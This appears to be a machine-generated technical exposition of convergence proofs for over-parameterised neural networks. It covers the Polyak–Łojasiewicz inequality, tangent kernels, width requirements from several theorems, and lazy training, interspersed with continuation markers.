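ReLU networks have spurious local minima at every width, so gradient descent cannot reach zero loss from every starting point. For very wide networks, however, several proofs show that gradient descent reaches zero loss from a random start with high probability. They do this by showing that the gradient stays large compared with the loss all along the training path, without classifying critical points.

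### The PL inequality

A loss $f$ with lowest value $f^*$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant $\mu>0$ if, at every point $x$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ge\mu\,\bigl(f(x)-f^*\bigr).$$

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, trace it to work that Polyak and Łojasiewicz published separately in 1963. Its appeal is a one-line convergence proof. By the descent lemma, a step of size $\eta\le1/\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$, so

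$$f(x_{k+1})-f^*\le(1-\eta\mu)\bigl(f(x_k)-f^*\bigr).$$

The excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. If $\eta\mu=0.01$, a tenfold reduction takes at most about 230 steps.

The inequality does not require convexity. The function $x^2+3\sin^2x$ satisfies it, although its curvature at $x=\pi/2$ is $-4$. But the inequality forces every critical point to be a global minimum, because its left side is zero there. Neural networks therefore cannot satisfy it everywhere. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a two-layer linear network usually fails it at the all-zero weights. The proofs for wide networks establish the inequality only in the region that training visits.

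### From the tangent kernel to the PL inequality

Let $u$ be the vector of the network's $n$ predictions on its training examples and $e=u-y$ the vector of errors. The formulas are simplest if the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, $L=\frac12\|e\|^2$, which is $n$ times the average and has the same minima. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix with one row per example and one column per weight, whose row $i$ is the gradient of the prediction $u_i$. The chain rule gives $\nabla L=J^\top e$, so

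$$\|\nabla L\|^2=e^\top JJ^\top e\ge\lambda_{\min}(JJ^\top)\,\|e\|^2=2\lambda_{\min}(JJ^\top)\,L .$$

The $n\times n$ matrix $K=JJ^\top$ is the tangent kernel. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's predictions on examples $i$ and $j$, so it measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the prediction on the other. Since the lowest possible loss here is zero, the PL inequality holds at every weight setting, with $\mu=\lambda_{\min}(K)$ evaluated at those weights. As long as $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ stays above a fixed positive number, the loss falls exponentially under gradient flow.

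The toy network with two weights and loss $\frac12(vw-1)^2$ has $J=(w,v)$, so its tangent kernel is the single number $v^2+w^2$. Gradient flow keeps $v^2-w^2$ constant, so if it starts at $v=2$, $w=0$, the kernel never drops below 4 and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-8t}$. If it starts at $v=0.5$, $w=-0.5$, the kernel shrinks from 0.5 to zero as the weights approach the saddle at the origin.

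The formula $\nabla L=J^\top e$ also shows what every bad critical point has in common. If the gradient is zero but $e$ is not, then $e$ is a combination of the rows of $J$ that adds up to zero. The rows are linearly dependent, so $J$ has rank below $n$. The spurious minima of the previous section all have this property:

- On the plateau where every neuron is off, $J$ is zero.
- In the sigmoid example with three training points, every column of $J$ has the form $\alpha+\beta x$ when written as a function of the input, so $J$ has rank 2.
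- In Yun and colleagues' construction with two active ReLU neurons, the columns have the same form, and the rank is again 2 for three points.

The converse is false, because a point with a rank-deficient Jacobian is critical only if the errors satisfy $J^\top e=0$. However, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that every such point is a bad critical point for some set of labels. A network with fewer weights than examples always has a rank-deficient Jacobian, so no region of its weight space satisfies the PL inequality with $f^*=0$ for every set of labels.

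With $p$ weights and $p\ge n$, the $n\times p$ matrices of rank below $n$ form a set with $p-n+1$ fewer dimensions than the space of all $n\times p$ matrices, so Liu and colleagues expect the Jacobian to have full rank at most weight settings. This argument is only a heuristic, because ReLU networks have regions of weight space with positive volume where the neurons are dead and the Jacobian is zero.

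### The predictions of a two-layer ReLU network

Du and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea for the network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r\sigma(w_r^\top x)$. The hidden weights $w_r$ start as independent standard Gaussians, the output weights $a_r$ are random signs that stay fixed, and every input has length 1.

Under gradient flow the weights change at the rate $-J^\top e$, so the predictions change at the rate

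$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(t)\,e,\qquad H_{ij}(t)=x_i^\top x_j\cdot\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\mathbb{1}\{w_r^\top x_i\ge0,\ w_r^\top x_j\ge0\}.$$

Here $H$ is the tangent kernel of this network. Each entry is the inner product of two inputs multiplied by the share of neurons active on both. $H$ depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which examples. If $H$ never changed, the part of the error along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ would decay exactly as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

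In an infinitely wide network, the share of neurons becomes a probability. Two inputs at angle $\theta_{ij}$ activate the same Gaussian neuron with probability $(\pi-\theta_{ij})/2\pi$, because the two half-spaces of suitable weights overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta_{ij}$. The limiting kernel is therefore

$$H^\infty_{ij}=\cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}.$$

Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$. Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ whenever no two inputs are parallel. The entries of $H^\infty$ are the average inner products of the functions $\phi_i(w)=x_i\,\mathbb{1}\{w^\top x_i\ge0\}$, so $\lambda_0=0$ only if some combination $\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i$, with coefficients not all zero, vanishes for almost every $w$. The function $\phi_i$ jumps by $x_i$ where $w$ crosses the hyperplane perpendicular to $x_i$. If no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes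 all differ, so some point on the $i$-th one lies on none of the others. The sum jumps by $\alpha_ix_i$ there, but a sum that vanishes almost everywhere cannot jump, so $\alpha_i=0$ for every $i$.

### Why the kernel barely changes

The proof must show that $\lambda_{\min}(H(t))$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$ for all time. It combines three estimates, and each random estimate may fail with probability at most $\delta$.

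At initialisation, each entry of $H(0)$ is an average over $m$ independent neurons. A standard bound on such averages shows that a width of order $n^2\log(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$ brings $H(0)$ within $\lambda_0/4$ of $H^\infty$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $H(0)$ is at least $\frac34\lambda_0$.

Next, suppose every neuron moves by at most some distance $R$. A neuron can switch on or off for example $i$ only if $|w_r(0)^\top x_i|<R$. This number is a standard Gaussian, so the probability is at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.8R$. Only such neurons can change the kernel, and the average change in an entry is at most $1.6R$. Adding up all $n^2$ entries bounds the change in the whole matrix by $1.6n^2R$ on average. By Markov's inequality, it is at most $1.6n^2R/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If

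$$R=0.157\,\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2},$$

the change is at most $\lambda_0/4$, which leaves $\lambda_{\min}(H)\ge\lambda_0/2$. The bound holds for every weight setting in the region at once, so the direction in which training moves the neurons is irrelevant.

The third estimate limits how far the neurons really move. Each one moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|e\|$, because its gradient contains the factor $1/\sqrt m$. While $\lambda_{\min}(H)\ge\lambda_0/2$, the error satisfies $\|e(t)\|\le e^{-\lambda_0t/2}\|e(0)\|$. Integrating the speed over all time gives a total distance of at most

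$$R'=\frac{2}{\lambda_0}\sqrt{\frac nm}\,\|e(0)\| .$$

(The published lemma omits the factor 2 because of a slip in the exponent, which does not change the order of the final width.)

The second estimate assumes that every neuron stays within distance $R$ of its initial position, and the third assumes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays at least $\lambda_0/2$. Each estimate supplies the other's assumption, so the proof avoids circularity by contradiction. Suppose $R'<R$ and some neuron first reaches distance $R$ at time $t_0$. Until then every neuron was within $R$, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least $\lambda_0/2$, and therefore no neuron can have moved further than $R'$. This is a contradiction, so no neuron ever reaches distance $R$, and the loss falls exponentially for all time.

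### The theorem

The condition $R'<R$ holds if

$$m>163\,\frac{n^5\|e(0)\|^2}{\lambda_0^4\delta^2}.$$

The initial error $\|e(0)\|^2$ is of order $n$ on average, and Markov's inequality bounds it by order $n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Du and colleagues conclude that for inputs of length 1 and bounded labels, a width of order

$$\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

is enough for gradient flow to satisfy $\|u(t)-y\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|u(0)-y\|^2$ at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start.

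The theorem depends on the labels only through their size, so it covers random labels like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The required width does not depend on the target loss. An earlier proof by Li and Liang needed more neurons for each smaller target, so it did not show that a fixed network reaches zero loss. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width, and later work did reduce it.

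Gradient descent with finite steps has the same guarantee at a width of the same order. With a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda_0/n^2$,

$$\|u(k)-y\|^2\le\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Bigr)^k\|u(0)-y\|^2 .$$

The proof separates the neurons that could switch on some example from those that cannot. The neurons that cannot switch contribute the main term, $-\eta He$, as in gradient flow, and those that could are few enough for their contribution to be treated as an error. The finite step adds a further error of up to $\eta^2n^2\|e\|^2$, which limits the step size to order $\lambda_0/n^2$. If no neuron switched, a step of $1/n$ would be safe for this loss, and a fixed reduction would take on the order of $n/\lambda_0$ steps rather than $n^2/\lambda_0^2$. With 1,000 examples and $\lambda_0=\frac14$, these expressions equal 4,000 and 16 million.

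Training the output weights as well adds a second positive semidefinite matrix to the kernel. This addition cannot lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, and the same proof works with an extra logarithmic factor in the required width.

Du and colleagues also trained such networks on 1,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions with random Gaussian labels. Wider networks converged faster, fewer neurons switched and the maximum distance any neuron moved was smaller, as the proof predicts. The data are favourable, however, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes $\lambda_0$ about $\frac14$, not far below its maximum of $\frac12$.

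### Two inputs

For two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$, the limiting kernel has $\frac12$ on the diagonal and $h=\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$ off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are $\frac12+h$ and $\frac12-h$, so the smaller one is $\lambda_0=\frac12-|h|$. At 60 degrees, for example, $h=\frac12\cdot\frac13=\frac16$ and $\lambda_0=\frac13$.

The last column of the table uses the width condition above, with labels of $\pm1$ and a 10% chance of failure in each of the two uses of Markov's inequality.

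| Angle between inputs | $\lambda_0$ | Width relative to 90° | Neurons that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | $2.5\times10^8$ |
| 60° | 0.333 | 5 | $1.3\times10^9$ |
| 10° | 0.035 | 42,000 | $1.0\times10^{13}$ |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 940 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

For small angles $\lambda_0$ is roughly $\theta/2\pi$, so halving the angle multiplies the required width by about 16. A single pair of near-duplicate images in a large data set makes $\lambda_0$ tiny, because the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel matrix is never larger than that of the $2 \times 2$ submatrix for any pair.

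The small eigenvalue matters only if the labels of the two inputs differ. For $h>0$, the eigenvalue $\frac12+h$ has eigenvector $(1,1)$ and $\frac12-h$ has eigenvector $(1,-1)$. When the inputs are 10 degrees apart, a shared error decays at rate 0.965, while a difference between the two errors decays at rate 0.035. Two similar inputs with the same label can therefore train quickly, but the theorem's rate is the worst case over all labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) follows the training path of the same networks in more detail.

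The required widths are also far larger than necessary. When the two inputs are perpendicular, a neuron's response to one input changes only because of the error on that input, so the two examples train independently. Gradient flow fits a label of 1 if at least one neuron with output weight $+1$ starts active on that input. If the prediction is too low, this neuron's response grows until the error is gone. If it is too high, the active positive neurons shrink until the prediction reaches 1. The same holds for a label of $-1$ with the signs reversed. For each example, a neuron has the right sign and starts active with probability $\frac14$, so training with $m$ neurons fails with probability at most $2(3/4)^m$. Twenty neurons succeed more than 99% of the time, whereas the general proof requires 250 million.

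### Why bad critical points never enter the proof

In the region where every neuron is within $R$ of its starting point, $\lambda_{\min}(H)\ge\lambda_0/2$, so the Jacobian has rank $n$. Every bad critical point has a rank-deficient Jacobian, so the region contains none. The training path never leaves this region, so the proof needs no statement about strict saddles and no added noise.

The spurious minima still exist, but outside this region. For example, a typical active neuron would have to move about 0.7 to reach the plateau of dead neurons, while $R$ is always below 0.08. The failure probability $\delta$ includes the random starts that lie on or near such plateaus.

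The proof also does not assume that a global minimum exists. The loss falls to zero while the weights stay in the region, so the region must contain weights that fit all the labels.

### PL* on a ball

Liu and colleagues separate the general argument from the details of the ReLU network. They say a loss satisfies the PL* condition on a set $S$ if $\frac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu L$ at every point of $S$. Their opening definition omits the factor $\frac12$, but their proofs use it. The condition is local, and it uses zero where the PL condition uses the lowest loss.

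They argue that convexity is unsuitable here, even close to a minimum. An over-parameterised network's global minima usually form a curved surface, like the hyperbola $vw=1$ in the toy problem. The minima of a convex function always form a convex set, so the loss cannot be convex around a curved surface of minima. In the toy problem, the Hessian of $\frac12(vw-1)^2$ has a negative eigenvalue wherever $vw>1$, however close the point is to the hyperbola. The PL* condition avoids this problem because it uses only first derivatives of the predictions.

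If the condition holds on a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a global minimum and gradient descent converges to one at a linear rate. For gradient flow, the required radius follows from the length of the path. Under PL*, the square root of the loss falls by at least $\sqrt{\mu/2}$ per unit of distance travelled. It starts at $\|e(0)\|/\sqrt2$ and cannot go below zero, so the whole path is no longer than

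$$\frac{\|e(0)\|}{\sqrt\mu}.$$

In the toy problem, every point within distance 1 of the start $(2,0)$ has a kernel $v^2+w^2$ of at least 1. The gradient flow path is therefore at most 1 long and stays in this ball. It ends at about $(2.06,\,0.49)$, which is 0.49 from the start.

For finite steps, Liu and colleagues use the larger radius $2\Lambda\|e(0)\|/\mu$, where $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the predictions as a function of the weights. The weight vector must move at least $\|e(0)\|/\Lambda$ to reach a solution, but in a wide network this movement is spread over so many weights that each one changes very little.

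To prove PL* on a ball, they start with a kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is $\lambda_0>0$ at the centre and limit how much it can change. A network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation shows why width helps. The second derivative of its output with respect to the input weights of neuron $r$ is

$$\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma''(w_r^\top x)\,xx^\top,$$

and second derivatives involving two different neurons are zero. With unit inputs and output weights of $\pm1$, the Hessian of the output is therefore at most $\max|\sigma''|/\sqrt m$ in size, while its gradient keeps a size of order 1. As the width grows, the gradients of the predictions become almost constant over any fixed ball, and so does the kernel. Liu and colleagues prove this for smooth activations at any depth, with a width that grows very fast with the radius of the ball. The theorem excludes the ReLU, although they believe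 that it holds there too.

The PL* condition can hold without a nearly constant kernel. If the network applies a non-linear function to its final output, its kernel can change a lot even at infinite width. The condition still holds if the absolute value of that function's slope is at least some $\rho>0$, with $\mu$ multiplied by $\rho^2$.

Under PL*, stochastic gradient descent also converges to zero loss at a linear rate, because the gradient of every example vanishes at a perfect fit and the noise vanishes with it. The proof needs a larger ball and a smaller step size than the one for gradient descent. Liu and colleagues also define a weaker condition that requires the inequality only where the loss exceeds some $\epsilon$. Gradient descent then reaches a loss below $\epsilon$ at the same rate, even if the network is slightly too small to fit every example and has bad minima at lower losses.

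*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) applies the same argument to training with continuous random noise over a finite time. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) and *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) use it to prove similar local results for idealised, infinitely wide transformers.

### Measured PL constants are very small

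A PL constant guarantees a linear rate, but the rate can be too slow to be useful. Karimi and colleagues recall that Francis Bach raised this objection when they first presented their work in 2015. For a convex loss, gradient descent needs no PL constant to guarantee that the excess loss after $k$ steps is at most $\beta D^2/(2k)$, where $D$ is the initial distance to a minimum. If $\mu/\beta=10^{-8}$, the PL bound falls by only 1% in a million steps, while the convex bound becomes a million times smaller than it was after the first step.

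Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, measured the constant while training a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on two standard text data sets. They compared the squared gradient norm with the excess loss, using the final loss as an estimate of the lowest one. For the PL inequality to hold, $\mu$ would have to be about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$. With a step size of 1, even the larger value guarantees a tenfold reduction in the excess loss only after 23 million steps, much slower than the training they observed.

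This means that the PL inequality does not explain how fast this network trained. The result does not contradict the theorems, which concern far wider networks. Nor does it show that the gradient was that small throughout, because the PL constant must hold for the whole run, so a single flat stretch can determine it. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), which uses the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on a region as a local PL constant, also claims only that its condition is sufficient for fast convergence, not that it explains fast convergence in general.

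Islamov and colleagues compare several proposed alternatives. In the table, $x^*$ is a fixed global minimum, $x_p$ is the global minimum nearest to $x$, $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $f_i^*$ is the lowest value of $f_i$.

| Condition | Requirement | Bad critical points |
|---|---|---|
| PL | $\frac12\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\ge\mu(f(x)-f^*)$ | Impossible |
| Quasar-convexity | $\langle\nabla f(x),x-x^*\rangle\ge\theta(f(x)-f^*)$ | Impossible |
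| Aiming | $\langle\nabla f(x),x-x_p\rangle\ge\theta f(x)$ | Impossible |
| $\alpha$-$\beta$ | $\langle\nabla f_i(x),x-x_p\rangle\ge\alpha(f_i(x)-f_i(x_p))-\beta(f_i(x)-f_i^*)$ for every $i$, with $\alpha>\beta>0$ | Possible |

Quasar-convexity and aiming require every gradient step to point at least partly towards a solution. In the LSTM runs, early steps pointed partly away from the weights where training ended, so aiming failed too. Islamov and colleagues proposed the $\alpha$-$\beta$ condition, which tolerates such steps because its $\beta$ term can make the right side negative. They found values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that fit the training runs of many models, including image networks, the LSTM and language models with up to 160 million weights. They could check the condition only along those runs, with the final weights in place of $x_p$.

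The added generality weakens the guarantee. For stochastic gradient descent with a small step size, the bound on the excess loss does not go to zero. It levels off at

$$\frac{2\beta}{\alpha-\beta}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $f^*-f_i^*$, the amount by which the examples conflict. Their first example shows how weak this can be. It is the average of $\frac{s^2}{s^2+1}$ and $\frac{(s+1)^2}{(s+1)^2+1}$ with $s=x+y$. Its lowest value is 0.2, so $\sigma^2=0.2$, and the constants they give for it make the bound level off at 1.6 or more. The function itself never exceeds 1.

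If the network can fit every example, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the bound goes to zero. But then $f_i(x_p)=f_i^*$ for every example, so the two terms on the right of the $\alpha$-$\beta$ condition combine and the condition becomes aiming with $\theta=\alpha-\beta$, which excludes bad critical points. An over-parameterised ReLU network can therefore satisfy the $\alpha$-$\beta$ condition only on a region without spurious minima, and the same is true of PL* on a ball.

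## How much width the proofs need, and the lazy regime

The two-layer theorem requires a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $n^6$ alone is about $1.6\times10^{28}$ neurons, and the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ multiplies this by at least 16. Yet the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit random labels on the same images with one to two million weights. Later proofs narrowed this gap and covered deep networks, but they make different assumptions about the data, the activation, the starting weights and which layers are trained.

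### The first theorems for deep networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, study ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each. The $n$ training inputs have length 1, and any two are at least $\phi$ apart. The hidden weights start as Gaussians with variance $2/m$, and the input and output layers keep their random starting weights. If $m$ is at least some polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/\phi$, gradient descent converges to zero loss at a linear rate with high probability. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent and for convolutional and residual networks.

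Deep networks are harder to analyse than two-layer ones because a change in an early layer passes through every later layer. A single random layer can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, so bounding each layer separately gives a total bound of about $2^L$. Typical signals keep their length, because the ReLU removes about half of the squared length and the weight variance $2/m$ restores it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a product of many layers stretches vectors by at most order $\sqrt L$, both at the start and at all nearby weights.

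Proofs for deep networks also have to limit how many neurons switch on or off. The two-layer proof limits the movement of every neuron, but in a deep network only the total movement has a useful bound. Suppose the inputs to one layer's neurons change by a vector of length $\omega$. A typical input has size about $1/\sqrt m$, so for any threshold $z$, about $zm$ neurons start with an input smaller in size than $z/\sqrt m$ and might switch. Each of the others must change by at least $z/\sqrt m$ to switch, so at most $\omega^2m/z^2$ of them do. The sum of these two counts is smallest, up to constants, at $z=\omega^{2/3}$, so at most on the order of $\omega^{2/3}m$ neurons switch. Allen-Zhu and colleagues obtain this bound with an extra factor of $L$.

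Because few neurons switch, a PL inequality holds near the initialisation, as in the two-layer proof. The proof handles the kinks by adding an error term to the descent lemma, and this term matters less as the width grows.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not work out the polynomial in their width requirement. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, put it at order $n^{24}L^{12}/\phi^8$ for one output. For 50,000 examples, $n^{24}$ is about $6\times10^{112}$, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kinks.

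At about the same time, Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a theorem for smooth activations such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, with every layer training. It requires a width of order $2^{O(L)}n^4/\lambda^4$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel for the last hidden layer's weights. The power of $n$ is much smaller, but the width grows exponentially with depth because, in their analysis, each layer multiplies any deviation from the infinite-width kernel by a constant.

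Residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, avoid this growth. If each layer's output is scaled by a factor of order $1/L$ before it is added, the layer multiplies deviations by at most $1+c/L$ for some constant $c$, and all $L$ layers together multiply them by at most $(1+c/L)^L \le e^c$. The required width is then polynomial in depth. Du and colleagues present this as an advantage of residual networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that their own bounds are polynomial in depth for both residual and plain networks, so the exponential factor comes from the method of proof and does not show that plain deep networks need exponential width.

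### How the exponents came down

Zou and Gu reduced the required width for deep ReLU networks to order $n^8L^{12}/\phi^4$, and the number of steps from order $n^6L^2/\phi^2$ to $n^2L^2/\phi$, ignoring logarithms. They did this by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a sharper bound on the length of the training path. A shorter path stays closer to the start, where fewer neurons are enough to keep the network well behaved. For stochastic gradient descent, the required width is still of order $n^{17}$, though it falls as the batch size grows.

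For two-layer networks, their bound of $n^8/\phi^4$ has a higher power of $n$ than the earlier $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, but $\lambda_0$ can shrink as the data set grows. Their general lower bound for $\lambda_0$ is of order $\phi/n^2$, and substituting it turns the earlier bound into $n^{14}/\phi^4$. The exponent of $n$ therefore depends on which property of the data the theorem holds fixed, so comparisons between theorems with different data assumptions are only approximate.

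Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, count weights instead of neurons. Their network has one hidden layer, which starts with standard Gaussian weights. The output weights stay fixed at equal sizes, half positive and half negative. For random inputs on the unit sphere, with $n$ between $d$ and order $d^2$, gradient descent reaches zero loss if

$$md\ge Cn^2\ \text{ for smooth activations},\qquad md\ge C\,\frac{n^4}{d^2}\ \text{ for the ReLU}.$$

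With CIFAR-10's dimensions, ignoring the constant $C$, this means about 810,000 neurons with smooth activations or 220 million with ReLU. In their experiments, gradient descent fits the data once the number of weights exceeds $n$ by a constant factor.

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) proves convergence for deep ReLU networks with every layer trained and only the last hidden layer wide. Each layer's weights add a positive semidefinite matrix to the tangent kernel, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least that of $FF^\top$, the output layer's contribution. Row $i$ of $F$ lists the last hidden layer's outputs on example $i$. These outputs change continuously with the weights even when neurons switch on or off, so the proof does not have to count switches. The method does require at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training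 examples, because otherwise the smallest eigenvalue of $FF^\top$ is zero.

A width of $n$ can be enough if the output weights start at zero and all the other starting weights are multiplied by a large number. The hidden outputs become so large that tiny changes to the output weights fit the labels, and the hidden layers barely move. From a standard random start, a two-layer network needs order $n^2$ neurons. For deep networks, the abstract gives a cubic width, but the full condition is order $n^3\max(m',d)^3$, where $m'$ is the width of the other hidden layers. For CIFAR-10 this is at least $3.6\times10^{24}$ neurons.

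The smallest width requirement for a deep network with all layers trained is in Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. Up to logarithms, order $n$ weights suffice, or order $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer. The result holds for smooth activations and random data with well-behaved tails, provided no layer is much wider than the one before it.

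They use the part of the kernel that comes from the weights between the last two hidden layers. The gradient of each of these weights is the product of a signal from the earlier layer and one that comes back from the output. Two layers of $m$ neurons give $m^2$ such products per example, so the gradients of $n$ examples can be linearly independent when $m$ is far below $n$. An earlier bound on the starting kernel, in Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, covers ReLU networks but needs a layer of about $n$ neurons.

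The exact condition is that the number of weights between the last two hidden layers grows faster than $n\log^8n$. For 50,000 examples, $\sqrt n$ is about 224, but $\log^8n$ is about $1.9\times10^8$, so the condition would mean over three million neurons per layer. The convergence theorem also requires output weights with a starting variance of order $d^3n^2$. For CIFAR-10, these weights would typically be about 8.5 billion in size. To keep the starting predictions at zero, Bombari and colleagues duplicate each neuron in the last hidden layer and give the copy the opposite output weight.

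The last column of the table keeps only the powers of $n$ and $d$ in each bound, with $d=3{,}072$. It leaves out constants, logarithms, depth and factors such as $1/\lambda_0^4$ or $1/\phi^8$, so the actual requirements can be much larger.

| Theorem | Depth, activation | Data | Layers that train, starting weights | Width | Neurons for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | Two-layer, ReLU | No two inputs parallel | Hidden; Gaussian | $n^6$ | $1.6\times10^{28}$ |
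| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Inputs a distance $\phi$ apart | Hidden; Gaussian | $n^{24}$ | $6\times10^{112}$ |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | Deep, smooth | Non-degenerate inputs | All; Gaussian | $n^4$ | $6\times10^{18}$ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | Inputs a distance $\phi$ apart | Hidden; Gaussian | $n^8$ | $4\times10^{37}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two-layer, smooth | Random on a sphere | Hidden; Gaussian | $n^2/d$ | $8\times10^5$ |
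| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two-layer, ReLU | Random on a sphere | Hidden; Gaussian | $n^4/d^3$ | $2\times10^8$ |
| Nguyen | Two-layer, ReLU | Random | All; Gaussian | $n^2$ | $2.5\times10^9$ |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU | Random | All; Gaussian, small output weights | $(nd)^3$, last hidden layer | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth | Random | All; Gaussian, huge output weights | $\sqrt n$ | 224 |

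### Why about n weights is the floor

A network with $p$ weights maps each point of a $p$-dimensional space to a list of $n$ predictions. If $p<n$, the lists it can produce form a set of at most $p$ dimensions, which has zero volume in the $n$-dimensional space of labels. With two weights and three examples, the possible predictions form at most a surface in three-dimensional space, and a random list of labels almost never lies on it. Fitting random labels exactly therefore takes at least $n$ weights, or $10n$ if the network has ten outputs per example, which is 500,000 for CIFAR-10. Two neighbouring layers of $m$ neurons share $m^2$ weights, so $n$ weights correspond to about $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer.

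Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this limit also applies to approximate fits. Networks clearly below it can fit some labels very closely only with enormous weights. They also prove that gradient descent can succeed at any depth with order $n$ weights, up to logarithms. However, their proof sets the learning rate to zero in every layer except the last. Training then reduces to linear regression on random features, a convex problem, so the theorem does not explain how hidden layers train.

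Networks in practice are much closer to the floor than to most of the bounds in the table. Kawaguchi and Huang trained an 18-layer residual network with 11,169,994 weights to 100% accuracy on several training sets of 50,000 to 73,257 examples, including one with random images and random labels. On the smallest of these sets, the network has about 220 weights per example. Bombari and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on random data and found that the final loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached order $\sqrt n$. Their theorem does not cover this experiment, which used ordinary starting weights and Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight.

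The lower bound applies to arbitrary labels. Classification requires only that each output fall on the correct side of a threshold, and Bombari and colleagues cite proofs that ReLU networks can achieve this with a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$.

Having enough weights does not ensure that gradient descent finds a fit. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, construct zero-loss weights directly when the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples. In that case linear regression already fits generic data, and extra layers can slow gradient descent. The gradient of an early layer is multiplied by one activation slope for every layer above it, so ten slopes of 0.1 shrink it by a factor of $10^{10}$. CIFAR-10 has far more examples than coordinates, so the construction does not apply to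 it.

### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) call training "lazy" when the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They attribute this behaviour to the scale of the model's output, which is often chosen implicitly, and show that it is not specific to neural networks.

Let $h(w)$ be the vector of a model's predictions on the training examples, $J$ its Jacobian and $\alpha>0$ a scale factor. Train the model $\alpha h(w)$ on the loss

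$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\|\alpha h(w)-y\|^2 ,$$

where dividing by $\alpha^2$ only changes the units of time. With $e=\alpha h(w)-y$, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate $-\frac1\alpha J^\top e$ and the predictions at the rate $-JJ^\top e$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore slows the weights but not the predictions. If the starting output is zero and the kernel $JJ^\top$ has a positive smallest eigenvalue, a large enough $\alpha$ fits the labels while the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$.

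Over such a short distance the Jacobian hardly changes, and the model stays close to

$$\alpha h(w_0)+\alpha J(w_0)(w-w_0),$$

which is linear in the weights. The loss of this linear model is convex. Any model with a smooth enough output can be made lazy in this way, because the argument does not use its internal structure. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* states the result for essentially any parametric model whose starting output is close to zero. If it is far from zero, scaling it up also scales up the error that training has to remove.

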